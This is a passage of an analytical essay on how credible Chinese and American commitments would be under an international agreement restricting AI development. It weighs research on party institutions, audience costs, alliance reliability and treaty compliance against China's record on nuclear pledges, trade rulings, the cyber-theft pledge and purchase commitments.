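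Gehlbach and Keefer also cite Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou's finding that between 1978 and 1995 provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their jobs, when their provinces' economies did well. This suggests that the leadership kept its word about careers. But the leadership also wanted growth, so it had its own reasons to reward officials who delivered it. Gehlbach and Keefer do not offer a case in which China's top leader wanted to break a promise to his officials and their ability to resist stopped him, which would be stronger evidence.

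### Evidence from other countries

The 2007 draft also compares non-democracies around the world, using data from 1975 to 2004. Gehlbach and Keefer could not observe party institutions directly across so many countries, so they used the ruling party's age as a stand-in. Private investment tended to be higher by one percentage point of national income where the ruling party was ten years older; median private investment was about 12.5 per cent. The leader's time in office made no significant difference once they accounted for the party's age. Countries with older ruling parties also tended to have less corruption and a lower risk of expropriation, a relationship that was statistically significant in six of eight tests.

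A party's age is a poor measure of the institutional strength the theory is about. By Gehlbach and Keefer's own account, Mao wrecked the party's institutions in the Cultural Revolution, even as the party grew older. The abstract of the published article, *Investment without democracy* (Gehlbach and Keefer 2011), uses China as its illustration and doesn't mention the comparison between countries, so the cross-country figures have only the authority of a draft.

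*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth from 1960 to 2010 in up to 179 countries, divided into democracies, personalist autocracies and institutionalised autocracies, in which a party, legislature or army limits the ruler. Average yearly growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Because other differences between these countries could explain the gaps, the paper also estimates how income changed when a country moved from one type of government to another, controlling for permanent differences between countries, worldwide shocks and each country's income in the previous four years.

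The paper found no significant difference between democracies and institutionalised autocracies. Personalist autocracies did worse, with income per person about 1 per cent lower in the first year, but only in three of the seven pairings of measures of autocracy and personal rule. In the other four, neither kind of autocracy differed significantly from democracies. The measures of personal rule correlate weakly with one another, mostly at around 0.2, and classify Mao's rule inconsistently. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it was revised in January 2026.

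In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2025), Gehlbach said that economic performance depends mostly on whether a government can make credible commitments, and less on whether it is democratic. The study supports this only indirectly, since it measures growth and investment, not whether governments kept their promises. Private investment was lower under personalist rule when the researchers measured personalism by how far the ruler had consolidated power. When they instead counted the branches of government able to block a policy, the main weaknesses were in schooling, child mortality and civil war. The commitment theory explains low investment more naturally than it explains these outcomes.

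*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data going back to 1789, also finds that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, and that growth is positively correlated with party institutionalisation. Several sources of evidence suggest that organised parties are associated with better economic results, but none establishes that the parties caused those results by making rulers' promises credible.

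### Do parties restrain rulers, or do weak rulers keep parties?

Thomas Pepinsky, a political scientist, objected in 2014 that authoritarian institutions are products of the politics they are supposed to explain. A ruler who cannot safely cheat his colleagues may accept a strong party, while one who can will keep the party weak. Researchers would then find that rulers with strong parties behave better even if the parties had no effect. In her 2020 book *Constraining Dictatorship*, Anne Meng made the related argument that rulers who take office in a strong position have little need to share power through institutions.

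Gehlbach and Keefer replied to a version of this objection in 2007. They argued that rulers have least reason to build a strong party where people would invest anyway, so any unmeasured difference between countries should make parties look less useful than they are. This assumes their model is right about why rulers build parties. If rulers build them mainly because they are weak, unmeasured differences could instead make parties look more useful than they are.

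A better reply is that a ruler who accepts an institution because he is weak can still be bound by it. In the example of the two notables, only a ruler of middling strength has a use for the council, but it makes him pay when he would otherwise cheat. Gehlbach and colleagues argue that theories of authoritarian institutions should explain both why rulers accept them and what difference the institutions make. This answers the objection in theory, but the statistical studies still cannot easily separate the effect of a party from that of the weakness that led a ruler to accept it.

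The objection matters most to a foreign government when a promise has to last. If a party is strong only because the ruler is weak, its strength is still a useful sign of how he will behave this year. But when he becomes stronger, he can ignore the party or take it over, and promises that depended on it are no longer credible.

In *Accessing the State*, Meng offers a way to tell which institutions are likely to last. She argues that they constrain a ruler only when they shift power towards other people. A senior government post gives its holder money, authority and prestige, which he can use to build a following and in time become a credible challenger. The ruler then has to keep sharing power because it would be dangerous to stop. On this account, regular party congresses are weak evidence of restraint if the leader can take away any power base held by the people they promote.

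Blattman and colleagues write that Xi has systematically removed institutional checks on his power. If they are right, officials' failure to stop him counts against the 2007 draft's claim that the party's post-Mao arrangements would enforce themselves. Their data end two years before he took office, so their statement about Xi is a reading of recent events and not a result of the study.

### Foreign governments as outsiders

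None of these models includes a foreign government, but the outsiders in Gehlbach and Keefer's model are the closest equivalent. A foreign government cannot read the party's internal reports, and party members have no reason to resist on its behalf. If the comparison holds, a well-organised party gives foreigners no protection.

In some ways a foreign government is even worse off than an outsider in the model. The outsider knows that the ruler has robbed him, but a government that signs an agreement on AI restraint may not find out for years that China has broken it. Chinese officials might also gain from a breach, whereas party members in the model gain nothing from what the ruler takes from outsiders.

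But the model's outsiders are helpless because each of them is weak and cannot tell how many others the ruler has robbed. If the United States learned that China was cheating, it could impose sanctions or resume its own AI development without waiting for anyone to join in. So a powerful state largely avoids the outsiders' problem of acting together, though it still has to detect the cheating. It would need to act with others on measures that work only if several countries adopt them, such as some export restrictions, and each country would have to be persuaded that the breach was real.

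A powerful state can also decline to limit its own AI, so that it has less to lose if China cheats. This is equivalent to refusing to invest, which is how outsiders in the model protect themselves. As a result, everyone in the model forgoes profitable investments.

The 2007 draft's result for foreign direct investment is the closest thing to a test on foreigners. Gehlbach and Keefer assumed that foreign investors were more likely than domestic ones to be outsiders. An older ruling party was also associated with more foreign investment, but the estimated effect was less than a third as large as for private investment in general and was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that a strong party reassures its own members more than it reassures foreigners. But the evidence concerns companies, which can choose where to invest and can demand a higher return for taking a risk.

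Inspection would give a foreign government some of the knowledge party members already have of what the leader has done. China in the 1990s offers a partial precedent. Gehlbach and Keefer argue that the party leadership, which wanted private investment for growth, deliberately made it easier for outsiders to learn how the state treated other firms. A 1989 law let people sue government agencies, and cases rose from about 10,000 in 1989 to 98,000 in 1998. Plaintiffs won 35 per cent of them. Gehlbach and Keefer stress that the courts, which were not independent enforcers, helped because investors could see their decisions and the party did not want to lose the investment.

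By the same reasoning, Beijing would have a motive to accept inspection of its AI development if it wanted something in return that a foreign government could withhold, such as that government's own restraint. But inspection would probably do it more harm than the lawsuits did, because inspectors in a data centre might learn military secrets, whereas a court decision reveals how officials treated a company.

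Even perfect inspection would not guarantee full compliance. In the model, the ruler still seizes from some party members while all the others can see it, because he stops just short of the point at which they would resist. A government that behaved this way under an AI agreement would keep its violations just small enough that other states would not punish them, even if inspectors found every one. The agreement would still depend on how large a violation had to be before other states were willing to punish it.

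## The view that democracies make firmer promises

A government that keeps its violations too small for other states to punish can get away with them only if nobody at home makes an issue of them. In China, the people best placed to object owe their careers to the party whose leader they would be accusing. Many political scientists have concluded that democracies make firmer promises because their voters, rival politicians, judges and journalists do not depend on the leader in this way. On this view, even if democratic leaders are no more honest than others, one who breaks his word has to get past several groups, most of whom he cannot dismiss and some of whom would gain by exposing him.

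Having several such groups matters most when the breach is secret. In the earlier example, a state gained 10 by cheating and lost 12 if somebody found out. If only one body at home could expose the cheating, and had a 40 per cent chance of doing so, the expected penalty would be 4.8 and the state would cheat. If an opposition party, a newspaper, a committee of the legislature and a court each had a 40 per cent chance, and worked independently, all four would miss the breach only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). The expected penalty would then be about 10.4 (0.87 × 12), which is more than the state would gain by cheating. But if all four followed the same party, they would be little more likely to expose the breach than one body alone. That is roughly China's situation, and a very polarised democracy comes somewhat closer to it when one party controls the legislature and its supporters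 trust only friendly newspapers.

### Who could punish a democratic leader

Voters can remove a leader without running the risks that senior officials run in an autocracy. In the stag hunt described earlier, an official who moved alone against the leader lost 5, while one who lay low got 1. A voter who is alone in voting against the leader still gets the 1, so acting is worthwhile however small the chance that others will join in. The election also sets the date, so nobody has to organise a plot.

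Gibler and Hutchison argue that a leader's public commitment is credible only if the issue matters to the people who keep him in power, which in a democracy means the voters. Their example is John F. Kennedy's televised speech of October 1962, in which he told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announced a naval blockade. They argue that he could not have backed down afterwards without losing votes, because the public was alarmed. Most foreign policy does not alarm the public like this, and voters in safe countries worry more about taxes and the economy. Americans might come to care about a promise on AI as much as they cared about the missiles, or as little as they care about most treaties.

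Kenneth Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that having an opposition party makes a democracy's threats more informative. Opposition politicians want to replace the government, and they know more than foreigners do about whether it means what it says. If they think a threat is foolish or empty, they can gain by saying so. When they support it instead, foreigners have more reason to believe it. The same reasoning could apply to a promise. Beijing could judge how likely an AI agreement is to survive a change of government by whether the opposition endorses or denounces it.

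In practice, opposition parties seldom break with the government in a crisis. Gibler and Hutchison report that Schultz found opposition to only 5 of 31 retaliatory threats by democracies, and that opposition parties backed the leader in 24 of 34 cases in which another state challenged a democracy over territory. This may be because democratic leaders mostly make threats that deserve support. But if politicians back the leader whatever he does, foreigners learn little from their support. Support for an agreement on restraint may be more informative, because politicians feel less pressure to back a deal with a rival than to back a leader whose country is under threat.

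A promise can be firmer when a legislature has to consent to it. Lisa Martin, in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), argued against the common view that legislatures mainly get in the way of international agreements. A government that has to win legislators over finds out early which promises it could not carry out, and is less likely to make them. Legislators who have agreed are also more likely to pass the laws and approve the money that the agreement needs. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote and the president's party has 53 seats, at least 14 senators from other parties must vote in favour, which puts part of the opposition on record in support.

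American courts can do little to enforce a promise of AI restraint unless Congress writes it into law. If Congress passed a law limiting the size of AI training runs, judges could enforce it against companies and perhaps against government agencies, even if the president objected. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international court's judgment did not bind Texas, although the United States had ratified the treaties behind it, because Congress had not turned the obligation into domestic law. Courts have not stopped presidents from leaving treaties either. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could establish relations with Beijing, members of Congress sued him, and the Supreme Court threw the case out in 1979.

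Openness matters most for AI because party elites offer foreigners little protection against secret cheating. Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies can make lasting bargains with one another partly because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and whether they carry them out. An American company secretly training a forbidden AI system would have to hide it from its own staff, its investors, reporters and members of Congress. With the same numbers as before, the chance of discovery has to be above five in six to deter cheating. A free press might close much of the gap between that threshold and the chance of discovery by foreign intelligence alone.

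Democracies can keep large secrets, however. The United States employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. That was in wartime, and Soviet spies found out anyway, but a government that thought AI as important as the bomb might take similar precautions. Openness would also protect Beijing better if a company broke the promise than if a military laboratory did, because the laboratory's staff could go to prison for talking to a reporter.

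### Why autocrats seldom tie their own hands

Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, accept Weeks's argument that some autocrats are as constrained as democratic leaders, but maintain that the type of regime still matters. In their account, a country's institutions set a usual level of constraint on its leader, generally higher in democracies, and leaders can move some way above or below it. A democratic leader can escape scrutiny for a time by acting in secret, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An autocrat can expose himself to more pressure, for instance by letting nationalist protests grow so that foreigners will think he cannot back down.

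Suppose one could measure how constrained a leader is on a scale from 0 to 10. A democratic leader might start at 7 and be able to move between 5 and 9, while an autocrat might start at 3 and be able to move between 1 and 6. An autocrat at 6 would then be more constrained than a democratic leader at 5. Researchers who compared these two would conclude that regime type made no difference, even though the democratic leader would start out much more constrained and would usually remain more constrained.

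Hyde and Saunders then ask why autocrats do not accept constraints more often, since doing so would bring them credibility. They answer that moving far from the usual level of constraint is difficult, and that increasing it is more dangerous for an autocrat than for a democratic leader. Protests he allows to impress foreigners may turn against him and, in the worst case, bring down the regime. Democratic leaders can take on more pressure at less risk because the public can punish or replace them without bringing down the system of government. However, they find it harder than autocrats to escape scrutiny.

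This helps to explain why an autocrat might fail to make himself believable even when he would benefit. A Chinese leader who wanted to reassure Washington about AI could, in principle, let journalists and legislators criticise any breach. But they could use the same freedom to discuss corruption or the succession, so gaining credibility on AI would make him more vulnerable on many other subjects. If he let them speak anyway, foreigners should take that more seriously than money or effort he had spent at the outset, because his critics would still be there if he later wanted to cheat.

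The argument's weakness is that almost any single case can fit it. Hyde and Saunders can say that a constrained autocrat chose to accept constraints and that an unconstrained democratic leader managed to escape them. They were reviewing existing research, not testing a new prediction. Their claim is about how often and how easily each kind of leader does these things, so only evidence on many countries could show that they are wrong.

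### Do democracies keep their agreements?

On cooperation in general, Brett Ashley Leeds found in 1999 that two democracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy did. That is discouraging for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which are a mixed pair. She reasoned that accountability can even make a democratic leader hesitate to sign, because he would suffer at home if he trusted an autocrat who then cheated him.

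Alliances allow a closer test, because a treaty states what each ally has promised and a war shows whether it keeps that promise. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that allies kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Using detailed records of what states had promised between 1816 and 1944, she also found that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to violate their treaties. She had expected both results because she thought that these states lose less by breaking their word. States were also more likely to fail their allies if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed.

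By these findings, China has both characteristics associated with broken promises, and the United States has one. The finding about changes in power is also a problem for an AI agreement, since each side would want one partly because it fears that AI will change the balance of power between them. The 75 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often such an agreement would hold. Allies usually choose each other because they share interests, and rivals who agreed to limit their AI would share fewer. Alliances also require sacrifices, so leaders who do not expect to honour them have reason not to sign.

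Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, addressed the objection that democracies change their leaders often. They collected data on when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than his predecessor had, as when a party of business gives way to a party of labour. They then looked at whether states ended two-country alliances before the date set in the treaty, using a sample covering 1919 to 2001. A change in the leader's supporters was associated with early termination in non-democracies but not in democracies.

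Leeds and colleagues provide the best evidence that democratic institutions make promises outlast the people who made them. They find that democracies change governments more often, but that each change does less damage to the previous government's agreements. What this means for China depends on how Xi's successor takes power. If the successor came from the same party and relied on the same officials, Leeds and colleagues might not count this as a change of supporters, and would have no particular reason to expect him to abandon a promise. He would be more likely to abandon one if he came to power by defeating Xi's allies.

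Early termination is also done openly. A state that stayed in an alliance but quietly neglected its obligations would look reliable by this measure, as would a state that stayed in an AI agreement and cheated. The study therefore supports the claim that democracies leave fewer agreements when their leaders' supporters change, but it provides no evidence about secret breaches, where the argument from openness would matter most.

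### Estimating the penalty country by country

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs from countries' actions, without relying on regime type. In their model, two countries choose each month to act peacefully, make a threat or similar move, or attack. The more hostile choice sets the level of hostility at the start of the next month. A country incurs its audience cost when it drops below the current level while its opponent stays there or goes higher. Each country considers how its choice will affect later months.

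They then looked for the audience costs that would make the actual behaviour of 179 pairs of countries most likely, over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. Most of the information comes from how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs down once it is in one. They did not assume that audience costs are higher in democracies, but found that on average they are, by a statistically significant margin. Most of the ten countries with the highest audience costs were democracies. But there were many exceptions, including Belarus and Turkmenistan, two autocracies with high audience costs, and Bangladesh, a democracy with one of the lowest.

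A statistical procedure sorted countries with similar costs into the groups below. The numbers show the size of the cost in the model's own units, so they are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

| Group of countries | Average audience cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies and partial democracies with no foreign rival and a directly elected leader | 17 | France, Brazil |
| The same, without a directly elected leader but with a free press | 17 | Mostly parliamentary democracies |
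| Democracies and partial democracies with a foreign rival | 14 | United States, India, Russia, Iran |
| Autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader | 12 | China, Vietnam |
| Partial or weak democracies with no rival, no directly elected leader and no free press | 11 | Indonesia, Cambodia |
| Autocracies with no such rules | 8 | Saudi Arabia, Swaziland |

The gap between the American and Chinese groups is small compared with the gap between France and Saudi Arabia. Having a rival lowers the American figure. Across all countries, audience costs correlated more strongly with the number of rivals (0.32) than with the usual democracy score (0.18). Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more leeway in dealing with an enemy. South Korea's costs, for example, were about the same as North Korea's. The democratic advantage may therefore be smallest in the relationships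 where it would be most useful, including the one between the United States and China.

The figure for China's group is probably too generous to China today. It is based on formal rules for removing a leader, and a rule that lets the National People's Congress remove the state president does not show that anyone could use it. The data also end in 2007, when Hu Jintao was in power. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco sorted the autocracies by Weeks's types, personalist leaders had lower audience costs than democratic ones. Regimes run by a party machine had slightly higher costs than democracies, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These estimates therefore support the view that democracies do better than the average autocracy, but they do not clearly support the view that democracies do better than a party that can control its leader.

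They also concern disputes, so they measure a different penalty from the one an AI agreement needs. Higher audience costs made a country start disputes more often in 81 per cent of cases, counting each country in each pair separately, because it expected its opponent to give way. They still made peace more likely in 65 per cent of cases, because opponents became less willing to start disputes. A public that punishes weakness may therefore make a government more predictable, but it will not necessarily hold the government to a promise of restraint, which a rival could easily portray as weakness.

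### Easier issues

Gibler and Hutchison accept the reasoning behind audience costs but doubt that the record shows what democracies can do on hard issues. They cite a count of disputes from 1946 to 1992 in which 2 of the 23 between fully democratic states concerned territory, compared with 31 of 74 between less democratic ones. Fully democratic states disagreed over issues such as fishing rights and sea boundaries. Gibler and Hutchison therefore object that democracies can choose which disputes to enter.

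Gibler and Hutchison also found a fault in the usual data on military disputes. The data include 451 clashes between armed forces, 353 of them begun by non-democracies. Because a clash almost by definition involves both sides, every one counts as a threat that the target resisted. When Gibler and Hutchison allowed for clashes, occupations and seizures, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. When they separated territorial disputes from the others, the advantage returned, but only in the non-territorial disputes. Between 1993 and 2001, democracies challenged autocracies over territory 17 times and backed down in 12 of those cases.

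Seventeen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a dispute over land differs from an agreement about AI. But the objection applies to promises as well as threats. The stakes in an AI agreement would be closer to those of a border war than a fishing dispute, at least for a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power. Evidence that democracies keep their word about small matters does not show Beijing how Washington would behave on a matter it thought decisive for its security.

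### Elections as a source of broken promises

Some scholars think the institutions that hold democratic leaders accountable also make their promises less reliable. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued that a democracy's commitments depend on shifting majorities. The voters who bear the burden of keeping a promise may not be those who wanted it, and a leader who listens to them will be tempted to drop it. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democratic allies honoured their commitments less often than autocratic allies did, which contradicts Leeds's result. The disagreement may come partly from how each study counted broken promises. Leeds looked closely at what each treaty required, and whether an ally that stays out of a war has broken its promise depends on the treaty's wording.

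Suppose that one American party would keep an AI agreement, the other would leave it, and each has an even chance of winning any presidential election. The agreement has a 50 per cent chance of surviving one election, 25 per cent of surviving two and 12.5 per cent of surviving three, or twelve years. If both parties would keep it, elections do not affect its survival. This may reconcile the alliance findings of Leeds, Mattes and Vogel with recent American experience. Both American parties supported the country's main alliances for most of the period studied, but they have disagreed about the climate and Iran agreements from the start.

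American presidents have repeatedly left agreements that their predecessors made. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. He withdrew lawfully, giving the six months' notice that the treaty required, but the other side still lost the benefit of the promise. Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it and Trump left it again. Trump had told voters that he would leave the Iran and Paris agreements, so he faced an audience cost for staying in them. Elections, which were supposed to make presidents keep their country's promises, gave him a reason to withdraw.

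Obama joined both the Iran and Paris agreements without Senate approval, as presidents commonly do when they cannot expect to win two-thirds of the Senate. Such an agreement lacks the protection Martin described, because no senator from the other party has had to vote for it. In March 2015, before the Iran agreement was complete, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders to warn them that the next president could cancel it with a signature. Congress can still refuse money or pass laws that affect such an agreement, but members who had no part in making it have less reason to defend it.

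Courts would do almost nothing to hold a president to an AI agreement made in this way unless Congress had separately passed a law putting its limits into effect. Voters could still punish the president for leaving, but only if they cared, and his own supporters might reward him. The opposition, reporters and employees of the AI companies would still have reason to expose a secret breach, and none of them needs a Senate vote to speak. They would protect Beijing mainly against an American government that stayed in the agreement and cheated, because a president who wanted to leave could simply announce it.

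## The view that interests and inspection matter more, tested on China's record

George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he thought it no longer served the United States, and a dictator in his place might have done the same. Realists, the scholars who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, think any state keeps an agreement while it gains by doing so, or while others would catch it cheating and punish it. If they are right, foreigners judging a Chinese promise would do better to ask what China would gain by breaking it and who would punish it for doing so. They would learn little from asking whether the Politburo could remove Xi Jinping or whether China has an opposition party.

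The record of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the main naval powers from 1923, gives this view some support. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, while a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by a fifth. All three countries cheated, although the United States was a democracy, Italy a Fascist dictatorship and Japan something in between. Their form of government may still have affected how they cheated, since Japan's violations were systematic and often secret.

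### Why a good record may prove little

States mostly keep their treaties, usually without anyone threatening them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that threats were largely unnecessary. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, governments too weak to carry out what they had signed, or social and economic changes that nobody controlled. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues call these scholars the managerial school and accept their finding that compliance is high, but doubt that it applies to harder agreements, because states choose which agreements to sign.

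They compare the problem to judging a school orchestra. A school board member learns that her district's orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, attends fifteen concerts, hears few wrong notes and concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise avoid embarrassment by signing only agreements they will find easy to keep.

Suppose a state could make a hundred promises, and breaking the first would gain it 1, breaking the second 2, and so on up to 100. If the penalty for a breach is 20, the state will keep only the first twenty, and partners who know this will sign only those. If the penalty is 40, they will sign the first forty. The state's record is perfect in both cases, so anyone who looked only at compliance would conclude that penalties make no difference, even though doubling the penalty doubled the number of promises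 the state could credibly make.

Downs and colleagues reach a similar result with a model of trade. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would like the other to cut tariffs while it keeps its own. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

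An agreement is deep, in their terms, if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. By that measure, much Cold War arms control was shallow. SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979, let the number of missiles with several independently aimed warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985, which was close to what both sides had planned. The START agreement of 1991 cut warheads by about 40 per cent, but the Soviet Union collapsed that year, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done without it.

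So one has to ask both whether Beijing kept a promise and what it would have done if it had never made it. Of the eight promises below, China has kept some and broken others, and some are in dispute.

### Nuclear weapons and power plants

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised in a government statement never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise ever since. China and Russia exchanged similar pledges in 1994 and reaffirmed them in a 2001 friendship treaty, but no treaty commits China to no first use against the United States.

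Nobody can check China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first until China breaks it, so outsiders can only look for hints. For decades analysts believed that China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found three fields with some 300 new missile silos. Missiles in silos are useful for firing back quickly as well as for firing first, so the silos do not settle what China intends.

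For more than sixty years, China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has had little reason to break it. According to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026), China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 5,000. A first strike would have invited China's destruction under every leader from Mao Zedong on. The promise would face a harder test if China were losing a war over Taiwan, and China's interests may change as its arsenal grows. Beijing treats the pledge as proof of its restraint. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that China has refused three-way arms talks with Washington and Moscow since 2019 and has proposed a joint promise of no first use instead.

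The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. China refused to stop testing during the negotiations. It signed in September 1996, two months after the last of its 45 acknowledged tests, when it had finished the tests it most wanted. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that monitors testing, counts 178 states that have ratified it, but the treaty takes effect only when all 44 named states do so, and nine have not.

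The CTBTO already runs more than 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories. Some are in China, including a laboratory at the government's own data centre that measures radioactive particles. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. No station has recorded a Chinese test of that size since 1996, and the dispute is over smaller ones.

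In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a weapon at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating the treaty (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. An American official said there was very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion (NPR, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The CTBTO reported two very small events twelve seconds apart and would not assign a cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that studies earthquakes and explosions, had good data from only one station and found the signal consistent with either an explosion or a natural earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

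American officials say that China used decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the National Academies of Sciences, in which the greatest recorded reduction in the signal was a factor of 70, in salt. The report's estimate for rock, which is what China used at Lop Nur, was a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes, far below what the global network can be sure of catching. But at a known test site, scientists can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests, and two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory think this might reveal explosions of a few tonnes.

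China's interest in testing has probably grown. It has data from 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand for the United States, and it is enlarging its arsenal. The 2012 report said that secret tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that tests of up to 1,000 tonnes could help improve designs. Beijing calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test again "on an equal basis" with others.

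China's third nuclear promise concerns civil plants. Under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, in force since 1989, China lists civil facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, requires states without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to inspection but exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. The IAEA has picked only a few Chinese sites, and its yearly reports have concluded that the material it monitors there has stayed in peaceful use.

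China's promise not to divert fuel from inspected power reactors is easy to keep. It made the material for its weapons at military sites that were never on the list for inspection, so it would gain little by diverting the fuel. Under a looser promise, China and eight other states began publishing yearly figures for their civil plutonium in 1998, but China stopped after its figures for 2016. By then it was planning fast reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Beijing says the reactors are for electricity and points out that publication was voluntary. Still, it gave up this form of openness as its interest in secrecy grew.

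### Trade rulings, theft and purchases

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it accepted by treaty that panels of trade experts could rule on complaints against it. Other governments monitor its compliance, helped by companies that notice when China shuts them out. If the loser of a case does not comply, the winner may raise tariffs on its goods. Downs and colleagues note that under the previous trade regime the loser could block a ruling, and members had authorised sanctions only once. From 1995 approval of rulings and sanctions became automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues take this as evidence for their theory, because governments strengthened enforcement just as they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

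China has generally changed its rules after losing WTO cases, though often late. In 2014 the WTO ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and China removed its quotas and export taxes within a year. It was much slower over bank cards. A WTO panel ruled in 2012 that China was wrongly protecting UnionPay, its state-backed card network. China had until July 2013 to comply, but no American card company processed payments in the Chinese currency until American Express began in 2020. By then most Chinese shoppers were paying by phone with Alipay or WeChat.

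WTO remedies make delay attractive because they apply only to the future. If protecting an industry is worth 2 units a year and the case takes three years, a state that then repeals its rule keeps 6 units and owes nothing. Beijing says it respects and carries out the rulings, which is true in the sense that it has seldom openly refused. The interests behind a restriction can also lead to a new one after a ruling. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, this time citing national security.

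Democracies behave similarly. After losing a case over its cotton subsidies, the United States paid Brazil not to retaliate, first over several years and then with a final $300 million in 2014. The view that interests matter more than the form of government fits trade better than any other subject in this set.

In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama announced in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. The two sides published the understanding in separate statements and signed no treaty. American intelligence agencies and private security firms could partly check compliance by tracing break-ins to groups they had watched for years, but they could miss thefts and could not always prove who had ordered them.

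American officials had signalled before the visit that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so Beijing had an immediate reason to agree. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. FireEye dated the fall from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise did not start it. The firm suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. China promised to do what it was already doing, which fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described.

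The restraint did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, said that China was well outside the agreement. A month later, US prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on China, partly over the theft of technology, and a government already being punished for such theft has less reason to avoid it. Beijing denies that it ever supported the theft and says China is a victim of hacking.

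In January 2020 China and the United States signed the Phase One trade agreement. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, a commitment anyone can check from customs figures. Two years at the 2017 rate would have come to about $302 billion, so the target was about $502 billion. The economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that China bought about $289 billion, which was 57 per cent of the target and less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. For goods alone the figure was roughly 60 per cent, according to Legis1, a website that summarises reports on public policy.

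This agreement required little of China on industrial policy but a lot on purchases. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, in some experts' view, Chinese negotiators pushed most questions of industrial policy, such as subsidies and forced technology transfer, into future talks. The purchase commitments required China to buy far more than its importers wanted. The COVID-19 pandemic then reduced demand, and Boeing, which had expected large Chinese orders, could not deliver its best-selling airliner for much of 2020. The text allowed for market conditions and provided for consultation if unforeseen events caused delay, and Beijing relied on both provisions. In 2025 its embassy said China had "scrupulously fulfilled" its obligations, according to IBFD's *US Begins Investigation Into China's Compliance With Phase One Trade Agreement*.

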